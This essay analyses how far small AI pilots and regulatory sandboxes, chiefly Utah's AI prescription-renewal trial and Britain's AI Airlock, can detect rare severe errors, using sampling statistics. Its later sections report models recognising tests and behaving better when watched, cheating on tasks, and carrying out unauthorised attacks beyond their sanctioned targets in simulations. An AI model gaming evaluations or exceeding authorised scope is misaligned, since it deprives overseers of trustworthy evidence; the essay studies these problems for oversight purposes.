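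About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the status update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about the AI because in phase one a physician should stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a severe error would normally appear as a near miss rather than an incident. The AI's disagreements with physicians are therefore more informative. Doctronic graded them on a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk", but it did this grading itself, and the reviewing physicians were its own. The AI office has since started an independent review.

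Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Keeping physicians in charge for that long was cautious, but it meant the AI had not yet issued any renewals on its own authority. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October 2026, about two weeks before the original 12 months ended. Public reports do not make clear whether the office granted an extension or whether phase two has begun. Without an extension, phase one would have taken up most of the trial, leaving little or no evidence about the arrangement the state set out to test.

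### What a clean record would rule out

Suppose the pilot completes both of its fully reviewed phases and physicians find no severe errors. By the rule of three, finding none in 250 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, and finding none in 1,250 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.24%. At 0.24%, a service with 100,000 patients would make severe errors for 240 of them.

Those bounds are based on everyone who asks for a renewal. If the system continues to recommend renewal in 72% of cases, only about 900 of the 1,250 patients would get one on the AI's recommendation, and the bound for those patients would be 0.33%. Repeat use increases the number of renewals, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. But a second renewal for the same patient tests the system on much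 the same medical history, so it adds less evidence than a new patient would.

If 1,250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have about 6.5 patients. For a fault that affects only one drug, seeing no failures in six or seven patients rules out only failure rates above roughly 37%. In practice, patients will cluster on the common drugs, and some drugs on the list may have none. Dividing the evidence by drug is pessimistic, however, because many faults, such as misreading a label or overlooking an allergy, could occur with any drug. For those faults, the pooled figure of 0.24% applies.

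For the most dangerous drugs, though, the pooled figure understates how high the error rate could be. The list has five drugs that prevent blood clots, counting aspirin. If renewals were spread evenly across the list, about 33 of the 1,250 patients would be renewing one of these five, and finding no severe errors among them would still be consistent with a severe error rate of up to 9%. The disputed rule of 250 prescriptions per class would lower that limit to 1.2%.

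All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise every severe error. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) gave reasons to doubt this in a memo of 6 May, which compared dispensing records with full medical records. A dispensing record does not reliably include recent laboratory results, a new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a note that a doctor stopped the drug at the last visit. If the patient doesn't mention these things, the AI will miss them, and so will a physician who judges the case on the information that the AI gathered. Physicians judged the renewals in the published results this way. The error might be discovered only when the patient falls ill, and perhaps not even then, because some patients on blood thinners bleed even after a sound renewal.

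### When physicians check only a sample

In phase three, physicians would never see most renewals. If they review a random share *s* of them, and *k* renewals are bad, then

chance of reviewing at least one bad renewal = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

With 10% sampling, the system has to issue 29 bad renewals before there is a 95% chance that a physician has reviewed at least one. With 5% sampling, it has to issue 59. For a 50% chance, the numbers are seven and 14.

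If every bad renewal killed the patient, people would probably notice the deaths long before the sample included a bad renewal. Sampling matters more for errors that are dangerous but only occasionally fatal. Suppose one bad renewal in 30 leads to a death. By the time a 10% sample has a 95% chance of including a bad renewal, the expected number of deaths would be about one, or about two with a 5% sample.

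The trial also has to include many renewals. If one renewal in 10,000 is bad, a 10% sample will include an average of one bad renewal for every 100,000 in the trial. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the trial would need about 300,000 renewals with a 10% sample, or about 600,000 with a 5% sample.

In phase three, Doctronic plans to supplement physician review with a language model that checks every interaction. The model would cover the cases that physicians skip and might well catch careless mistakes. But it would have little information for detecting an error when the patient's history is missing something important, and the agreement doesn't specify what share of errors it must catch. Physicians would also analyse escalated cases every quarter, but the system or a person will already have flagged those.

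### The dispute with physicians

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending it immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the practitioner has to reconsider the dose, the side effects, possible interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

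The Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also invited the board to help review the data, and the two have since formed a joint working group.

The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it offers little support for the later phases. A physician's approval protects the patient whether or not the AI is any good, and phase two removes that approval. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". It cited Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, and an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the law professor Sara Gerke and colleagues. The state answers that each phase must prove safe before the next begins.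 Results from 250 patients could provide some evidence of safety where common errors are concerned, but an error that affects one patient in 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of occurring at least once among them.

The state also argues that the drugs are low-risk. According to the May memo, the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and outside clinical experts had more drugs removed before launch. Mello, who is otherwise critical, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the roughly 190 drugs carry little risk. That is probably true, but a rare fatal error is most likely to involve the riskier drugs on the list.

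The memo itself proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposes asking patients about bleeding before every refill, requiring a physician visit at about day 90 and keeping current laboratory results on file. It also proposes a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. These precautions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the list already excludes drugs needing laboratory monitoring. The state later reported in its slides that one drug had come off the list.

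These changes came from clinicians on Utah's medical and pharmacy boards, who had raised concerns about particular drugs. The AI office consulted experts and drafted the new rules without waiting for a patient to be harmed. For known dangers of well-studied drugs, having experts review the list was faster than any trial could be, but it offers less protection against mistakes peculiar to the AI.

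TechTarget summarises Mello's main worries as unclear accountability when an error injures a patient and "scope creep", in which a company changes its tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Both affect detection. A lawsuit can reveal a hidden harm, but Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it could not be held liable for malpractice. The AI office proposed deleting that clause and lifting a cap on damages for renewals made under the pilot. On scope, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. The AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

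Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for medical AI, with common standards for when a tool is ready for clinical use. The state's slides list a similar option for permanent law, in which a tool would go through a supervised "digital residency" after federal evaluation.

Outside security researchers have also found weaknesses in Doctronic's technology by trying to make it misbehave. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that they used the company's public chatbot and that the Utah system has some separate safeguards. The AI office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

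The state's best argument is that easier renewals could keep people on their medicines and prevent more deaths than the system's errors might cause. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. The pilot may eventually test whether easier renewals keep people on their medicines, since the office plans to measure benefits in later phases. But weighing the benefits against the harm also requires an estimate of how often the system makes fatal errors, and 1,250 patients are too few to provide one.

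### The acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a similar trial with Nolla Health, whose AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

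Physicians would review 500 or 600 patients' prescriptions in full, depending on whether the 500 include the first 100. If they found no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% with 500 patients or 0.5% with 600, at least twice the bound for Doctronic's first two phases. Reviewing fewer patients is easier to defend here because Nolla's system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne, and chooses only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

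On the other hand, Doctronic's patients already have a clinician's prescription, while Nolla's system makes the initial decision from facial images and structured clinical data. Its most serious error may therefore be a missed diagnosis, such as a skin cancer misdiagnosed as acne, and a review of the prescription the next day might not reveal it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure provides almost no information about errors of this kind.

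Gerke also asked, in comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before use. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Federal review would give a second regulator the chance to ask for evidence about rare harms. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case.

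## What have evaluations of sandboxes measured, and what have they found?

Utah's prescription pilot produces figures on how often physicians disagree with the AI, but researchers evaluating other sandboxes have mostly measured how much money participating firms raised, or asked regulators and firms what they learned. The results are moderately encouraging, but they provide little evidence on whether sandboxes detect harm sooner than ordinary supervision.

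### Money raised by financial firms

The best-known study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), followed firms from the first five intakes of the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox in Britain. The regulator accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied, and each test lasted about six months. Because the firms entered in batches between November 2016 and April 2019, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Of the firms that entered, 75% were still operating, compared with 60% of similar firms that never did.

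Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox worked partly by reassuring investors who knew little about the firms. The gains in funding were larger for small and young firms, and among foreign and first-time investors. But they caution that firms did not enter at random. A firm may apply just as its product starts to look promising, in which case it might have raised the money without the sandbox.

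In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to tell whether the sandbox strengthened firms or selected stronger ones. They matched each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same industry and year, which left 38 pairs with usable funding data. The sandbox firms raised money in 17% of quarters and the matched firms in 13%. However, the sandbox firms had raised money in 20% of quarters before they entered and 16% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox mostly selected stronger firms and did little to strengthen them.

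In 2024 the same three economists reworked the earlier study's analysis to let the effect of entry vary, and the average effect on capital raised was no longer statistically significant. The sandbox may still have an effect, since samples this small could easily miss a modest one. But the 15% figure is less certain than it looks when people quote it alone.

The evidence from other countries is weaker. Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, compared nine countries that had introduced sandboxes with nine similarly competitive countries that had not. In the sandbox countries, total venture investment in financial technology rose by an average of 37.7% and the average size of an investment by 86.4%. Both rose significantly more than in the other group, but the number of investments did not rise significantly more. The sample is small, and governments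 may have adopted sandboxes because their industries were already growing quickly, so it is hard to know how much of the growth the sandboxes caused.

Governments often report how sandboxes benefited the participating firms. South Korea's financial sandbox had brought in about 273 billion won of investment by early 2021, and the participating companies had 1,237 staff dedicated to the projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *88 Innovation Finance Cases in Testing Phase... 273.2 Billion KRW Investment Results*. The British regulator's 2017 review of its own sandbox listed four successes. The law professor Hilary Allen points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that three of them chiefly benefited the firms: a faster route to market, easier access to finance, and more products tested. The fourth was that officials had worked with firms to build in safeguards for consumers, which doesn't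 show whether the safeguards worked.

None of these studies counted injured customers, and Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers at all. Two findings are still relevant to whether a regulator can detect harm in time. If entering a sandbox does bring in capital, it probably also speeds up a product's spread. The effect on funding was strongest in the first two to four quarters after entry, so money for expansion would arrive while the six-month test was still running or soon after it ended. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two or three quarters later. This is good for competition, but similar products may spread among firms that nobody is watching as closely.

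### Questions that did not need a live test

A 2019 report by the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance examined whether sandboxes were worthwhile. According to Allen, it concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions that sandbox tests raised without testing on real customers. An office that answers firms' questions could often resolve them more cheaply. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

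The questions in that report were about regulation, such as which licence a firm needs. Guidance can answer those questions, but it cannot show how often a product fails in use. If most legal questions can be answered without a live test, the best reason to run one is to see how the product behaves with real customers, which the funding studies did not measure.

Regulators could in principle observe more use by pooling their tests. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, tried a version of this in October 2020, when it opened applications for firms to test in several countries at once. To pass the assessment, a firm had to satisfy the regulator in every country where it wanted to test. Nine of 38 applications passed, and only two firms reached live testing. Allen notes that the network has not run another round.

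### What regulators say they learned

The evidence on learning comes mainly from people who took part. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, ran three sandboxes in 2019/20, on software that triages patients, AI in screening and diagnosis, and digital agencies for homecare workers. It put the third on hold during the pandemic. Its researchers and Carl Macrae, a professor of organisational behaviour at the University of Nottingham, evaluated all three. They concentrated on the experiences of participants, staff and other interested organisations.

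Evaluators concluded that the Care Quality Commission's (CQC) sandboxes were an effective way to address regulatory problems. Firms liked helping to shape the rules, and many thought better of CQC afterwards. In the diagnostic round, CQC found that healthcare providers using machine learning needed good governance of its clinical, technical and human aspects. This finding is useful to inspectors, but it doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

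The evaluation described two problems. Firms worried about exposing commercial secrets, so the Commission used non-disclosure agreements. These may have been necessary to get the firms to talk, but an agreement that protects a product's design can also make it harder to warn others about a fault in it. Participants and staff also said the Commission could have been clearer about how it would act on the recommendations.

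In a 2024 ethnography of a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis, Macrae and Ansell found that officials were committed to learning because they were aware of how much they did not know, and that the sandbox gave them room to explore. Regulators from sandboxes in five jurisdictions told Alaassar and colleagues, in interviews for a study published in 2020, that working with firms had improved their understanding of technological risks and of the limits of existing rules. There is no reason to doubt these accounts, but people can only describe the risks they noticed, so interviews are a poor way to find out what a sandbox missed.

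Learning is also a central aim of the AI sandboxes that Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand have planned or launched, mostly without comprehensive AI laws. Colombia's sandbox contributed to the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI. None of the six seems to have published a final exit report. They also don't appear to have tried different rules side by side and compared the outcomes, as an experiment on the rules themselves would require.

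### The AI Airlock

Britain's AI Airlock is a sandbox for AI medical devices, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025, and MHRA has published much more detail about it than is available for most sandboxes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 applicants sought a place, five got one and four finished.

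The agency's summary of the results reports no severe harm to a patient. This is unsurprising, because some tests took place on computers or in workshops, and where a product ran in a hospital, clinicians did not use its output to make decisions about patients. The agency stresses in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the Airlock is "not a route to market", and that it can learn about products without affecting patient care. This protects patients well, but it also means that a dangerous error could be discovered only if somebody checked the output and recognised the error.

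The clearest numerical result came from SmartGuideline, a tool by the company AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions using passages it looks up in official British clinical guidelines. Over 436 medical questions it produced no hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported statements), while a baseline model produced 23. This is strong evidence that looking up the guidelines helps. By the rule of three, however, the tool could hallucinate in up to about 0.7% of answers. If it made a dangerous error once in 10,000 answers, a test of 436 questions would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Repeating the same questions would have added little, because the tool gave very similar answers each time. The MHRA warns that hallucinations may be rare in testing before a product reaches the market, and recommends monitoring afterwards.

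Philips tested a feature that drafts the summary of a radiology report, using 4,000 artificial reports generated by a language model. If one summary in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, 4,000 summaries would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. But the team did not assess the summaries' clinical accuracy, because there were too many to check in the time available. It concentrated on the quality of the writing, partly by having another language model judge it, and the MHRA worried that one model might repeat the other's errors instead of catching them. A dangerous mistake could therefore have gone unnoticed in the largest test in the pilot. Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answers from aircraft software can take longer than running the program, and their warning applies here too.

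Newton's Tree tested a system that monitors other medical AI in use. Researchers reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that staff at one of them relied too heavily on the AI, partly because of tiredness, time pressure and inexperience. This is the Airlock's most useful finding about severe harm, because over-reliance removes the human check that would otherwise stop an occasional bad error, and it was common enough for a small study to detect. The MHRA acknowledges that the sample may have been too small to detect small effects and that the results may not apply to other hospitals.

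The fourth company, OncoFlow, worked on explaining AI recommendations to cancer specialists. Its tests showed that when guidelines were hard to search or data were sparse, as with rare tumours, the system risked confidently making unsupported suggestions. The company's answer was to flag uncertain cases for a person to review. The testers found this dangerous weakness by looking where one was likely, but they did not establish how often it would occur.

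The agency did not inspect the companies' technical files and had no access to the datasets used for testing. It said this was because the pilot was meant to expose problems with regulation, not to certify products. That is fair, but it means a clean result from the Airlock depends largely on the company's own choice of test cases.

Other countries' AI sandboxes are similarly limited in scope. Norway's sandbox and one in Britain deal with privacy law, and Spain's mostly helps developers of high-risk systems comply with the EU AI Act. Neither task requires the tens of thousands of uses that would expose a rare fault. The Mandarin leak in the Singaporean pilot was potentially serious, but a tester could trigger it at will.

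London's newest sandbox may come closer to observing real harm. Think Digital Partners' *MHRA launches London AI health sandbox to accelerate NHS adoption* (2026) reports that up to ten manufacturers will deploy AI devices in live clinical settings. How much this can reveal depends on the number of cases. If each of ten products handled 30,000 cases without a severe error, and reviewers would have recognised one, the results would rule out a severe error rate above about 1 in 10,000 for each product. If 30,000 cases were instead split evenly across all ten, the bound for each would be only about 1 in 1,000. The MHRA's announcement, *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*, emphasises more evidence of benefit and earlier access for patients, alongside high standards of safety.

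### Canada's crypto platforms

More use helps only if officials notice what it reveals. The law professor Douglas Sarro studied how Canadian provincial securities regulators used sandboxes to oversee crypto-asset trading platforms. Firms are supposed to leave a sandbox and then follow the ordinary rules, but Sarro found that the regulators kept using the sandbox's tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left.

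The regulators therefore had plenty of time and many real customers to learn from. Yet according to Sarro, whose study Allen quotes at length, they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from traditional securities trading, or when consumers had already suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention to the regulators' apparent inaction.

The study covers one industry in one country, and Sarro's material does not show how regulators would have done without a sandbox; they might have been even slower. Acting on familiar risks is also worthwhile, as with the drug precautions proposed in Utah. The second situation is the worrying one, because a new kind of AI failure may resemble nothing the regulator has seen before. If officials wait until it becomes a public scandal, the sandbox has given them no head start.

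### Who gets in, and who is watching

Sandbox participation is voluntary. Allen argues that this skews what regulators learn, because they do not see firms that designed their products to comply with existing law or firms that claim the law does not apply to them. Regulators then choose among the applicants, often with few established criteria.

For rare harms, a skewed sample can be worse than a small one, because more testing does not correct the skew. Suppose careful firms account for 80% of a product's use and have one severe failure per 10,000 uses, while careless firms account for the other 20% and have one per 1,000. If only careful firms enter the sandbox, even a very large trial will produce an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, although the rate across the whole market is 2.8 in 10,000.

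There is some evidence of selection in this direction. Hellmann and colleagues' results suggest that the British financial sandbox admitted stronger firms, and the Airlock favoured applicants that already had the data and facilities for testing. But a firm that raises money easily is not necessarily safe, and sandboxes may also attract unusually risky products, since those are most likely to need a rule waived. Comparing accepted firms with rejected ones would help settle which effect is larger, but the Financial Conduct Authority publishes only the names of the firms it accepts.

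Allen's other concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without corruption, because officials who get most of their information from a firm may gradually adopt its view of the risks, especially if they lack the technical knowledge to challenge it. In a sandbox, they have also chosen the firm and are partly responsible for its success. Allen thinks that regulators who become "cheerleaders" for their firms may be less objective and less willing to share what they learn with other regulators. Any resulting delay could matter a great deal if the same AI product were on trial in several countries.

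Allen explains why capture is likely but offers little measurement of how often it happens. British health regulators have had mixed experience. In its evaluation, the Care Quality Commission admitted that its sandbox "trod a difficult line" between supporting experiments and regulating, but concluded that it had managed the risk. Macrae interviewed 25 people to evaluate the Airlock. One stakeholder described the committee and the Airlock team as a "firewall" between the stakeholder's side and the companies, and thought this had helped to maintain independence. Both evaluations relied heavily on the views of people involved in the programmes, who may not be the best judges of their own independence.

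Allen also doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing any rules, and cites mistakes by models from 2024. AI has become far more capable since then, but the arguments about selection and capture do not depend on how useful it is. *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre much friendlier to deregulation, raises the same concern about favouritism. It recommends admitting as many qualified firms as possible and publishing detailed reports of all findings. Admitting more firms would make the sample less skewed, although those least interested in supervision could still stay away.

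### Common faults and gaps in the law

Defenders of sandboxes can argue that small trials were never meant to measure rare failure rates, and there is evidence that such trials can find common faults. The baseline model in the Airlock's test hallucinated in about 5% of its answers, and a 60-question test would have had about a 96% chance of exposing a fault that common. Finding such faults early is worthwhile because they can injure many people if nobody fixes them.

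Gaps in the law are even easier to find, because one case can reveal them. The Airlock showed that Britain's medical device rules do not specify whether or how a company may use artificial data as evidence that its product complies. It also found confusion over which problems with AI tools hospitals and manufacturers should formally report. Clearing up this confusion would not reveal a rare failure during a trial, but it could help regulators hear about one later. The MHRA said it would pass its findings to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, and the commission's report was out by September 2026, according to ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme.

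This is a good defence of sandboxes as a way to improve rules and remove common faults, but it is less help to a hospital or customer deciding whether to trust a product that has been through one. Cornelli and colleagues could not rule out that investors treated admission to the financial sandbox as an endorsement, and companies in the Airlock told Macrae that taking part had raised their profile and made them look more legitimate. A hospital that treated SmartGuideline's participation as evidence of safety would be relying on 436 questions to have revealed any rare errors.

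## Does a clean trial still count for new versions, hostile users and much wider use?

SmartGuideline's clean record over 436 questions applies to the version that AutoMedica tested. A hospital that buys the tool will probably use a later version, with more users and different questions. The rule of three does not account for those changes, and its assumptions often fail for AI in ways that make a product look safer than it is.

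### New versions

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The institute's chief executive wrote that it had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

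Suppose the institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol a thousand times without a success. By the rule of three, it could have soundly concluded that the model's success rate was below 0.3%. But that conclusion would not have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all eleven of its runs, implying a success rate of at least 76% at 95% confidence. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do but overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public product.

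The size of a change is hard to guess from a version's name. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at attacking computer systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported a much larger improvement, with success rising from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. A model can also change while keeping its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer build of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that completed one of AISI's earlier networks in six attempts out of ten, up from three. That difference could be luck, but the newer build also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

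Old evidence will tend to understate the danger of harms that depend on skill, such as hacking, because models are getting more skilled. It may overstate the danger of ordinary mistakes, since newer models often make fewer. Sometimes it is unclear whether old evidence understates or overstates the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different situations, and a regulator who had seen only one would have expected the wrong result from the other.

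Updates also split a trial's evidence between versions. If Doctronic replaced its model after 1,000 of Utah's 1,250 fully reviewed patients, only 250 would have tested the replacement. With no severe errors, the upper bound on the new model's severe-error rate would be 1.2% instead of 0.24%. A product can also change without the company deciding to change it. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that evidence decays when the online services and models behind a product change. An auditor who relies on a European sandbox's exit report would therefore need to check which version the sandbox tested.

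### Hostile and unusual users

The formulas for rare failures assume that failures happen at random, but a hostile user is trying to cause one. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 suspicious requests. A user who writes a program to send 30,000 different suspicious requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, by the same calculation regulators use to decide how large a trial to run. A failure rate that is tolerable among ordinary customers may therefore offer almost no protection against a determined attacker.

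A supervised pilot may have no hostile users. Patients in Utah's pilot must prove their identity, and a person planning fraud has good reason to wait until fewer people are watching. Suppose one customer in 5,000 will eventually try to deceive the system. If these people joined as readily as other customers, a pilot of 1,250 patients would have a 22% chance of including at least one. If they stay away, even a very large pilot won't reveal what they can do. Once somebody finds a trick that works, others can copy it, so the failure rate may jump soon after launch.

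Other people are missing from trials for innocent reasons. Suppose that 2% of eventual users have an unusual combination of illnesses, and that the system makes a severe error for one in 100 of them. Across all users, that is one severe error per 5,000 people. If nobody with that combination joins the trial, it will not detect these errors however long it runs. Sandboxes have a similar problem with firms, because they admit a skewed selection.

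Regulators can hire people to imitate attackers, which is much faster than waiting for real ones, but the test's value depends on how realistic the imitation is. Singh and colleagues warn that a sandbox may test only harmless faults, outdated attacks or attackers with unrealistic access. The attacks on Doctronic's public chatbot, for instance, don't show how well the Utah pilot's own safeguards work.

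### Supervision that prevents the failure

Singh and colleagues also list human supervisors among the things that can mask a failure. If physicians catch 95% of severe errors before they reach a pharmacy, and 1,250 patients come through unharmed, the rule of three puts the rate of injury with physicians in place below 0.24%. Without them, twenty times as many errors would get through, so the same record is compatible with a severe error rate of up to 4.8%.

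A trial can avoid much of this problem by counting the errors that supervisors stopped, as Utah does when it records disagreements between physicians and the AI. Some effects of supervision are harder to remove. Patients who know that a doctor will read their answers may answer more carefully, and pharmacists who see that a renewal came from an experimental system may check it more closely. Both habits could fade once the system is routine.

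### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the American companies' closed models, the newest in each family did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

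The evidence conflicts on whether models that can recognise a test behave differently because of it. In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

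But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that tests can also overstate the danger. All six models in the study handled safety decisions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation had the opposite effect to a right one. Some models may therefore fail safety tests because they misunderstand what the tester wants.

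Developers could help by publishing how much test awareness changes behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit records, up from 32–36% in three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The size matters a great deal for rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real uses, but recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, testers will see a rate of one in 10,000. They would need about 30,000 tests, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

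Live pilots have an advantage here because the requests come from real people, although a model might still detect instructions that mention a trial or a reviewing physician. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even validating a measure of test awareness requires data from real deployment. A pilot too small to reveal a rare failure could still supply some of that data.

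### Many copies of one model

If one physician misunderstands a guideline, others may not. Copies of an AI system are much more alike, so if one copy mishandles a certain kind of case, the others probably will too. A thousand similar cases therefore provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose a trial's uses fall into clusters of *m* similar cases, the outcome of each use has variance *v*, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation *r*. The variance of a cluster's total is

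*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

Independent cases would have a variance of only *mv*. The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of uses by the design effect gives the number of independent uses that would be equally informative.

Suppose an AI system renews 200 prescriptions for each of 30 drugs, 6,000 in total, without a severe error, and errors with the same drug have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.8, or about 160, so the 6,000 renewals provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. The upper bound on the severe error rate therefore rises from 0.05% to about 8%.

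| Correlation within each drug | Equivalent independent renewals | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 550 | 0.55% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 37 | 8% |

Which row applies depends on the fault. A wrong rule about one drug could affect nearly every patient who takes it, so the correlation would be close to 1. A blurred photograph of one patient's label has little bearing on the next patient's photograph, so the correlation would be low. Officials can't estimate the correlation from a clean trial, because there are no failures to calculate it from. They have to assume a value, and they can reasonably ask the developer to defend it. The formula is also only approximate here, because it describes the uncertainty of an average and not the chance of seeing no failures.

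An extreme case doesn't need the approximation. Suppose each drug has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a fault that harms every patient who takes it. The average risk per renewal is one in 1,000, and 6,000 independent renewals at that rate would have a 99.8% chance of including a failure. But this trial covers only 30 drugs, so its chance of including a failure is 3%. After launch, the harm would appear as a cluster of injuries among people taking the same drug.

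One advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds one can repair every copy at once. That is easier than retraining thousands of physicians, but somebody has to recognise the pattern first.

### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms depend on how many people use a system at once. Suppose investment firms use copies of one model to decide when to sell shares. In a pilot, the model manages 0.1% of the market. It misreads a news report and sells, other investors buy, and the price barely moves. Later, copies of the model manage 40% of the market. They all misread the same report and sell together. The price drops, which prompts them to sell more.

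A thousand pilots at 0.1%, run one after another, would include no crash of this kind. The expected number of harms is still *N* × *p*, but *p* is zero or nearly zero at pilot size, so a larger *N* doesn't help. The zero-event bound would be accurate for small deployments but wouldn't apply to the large one.

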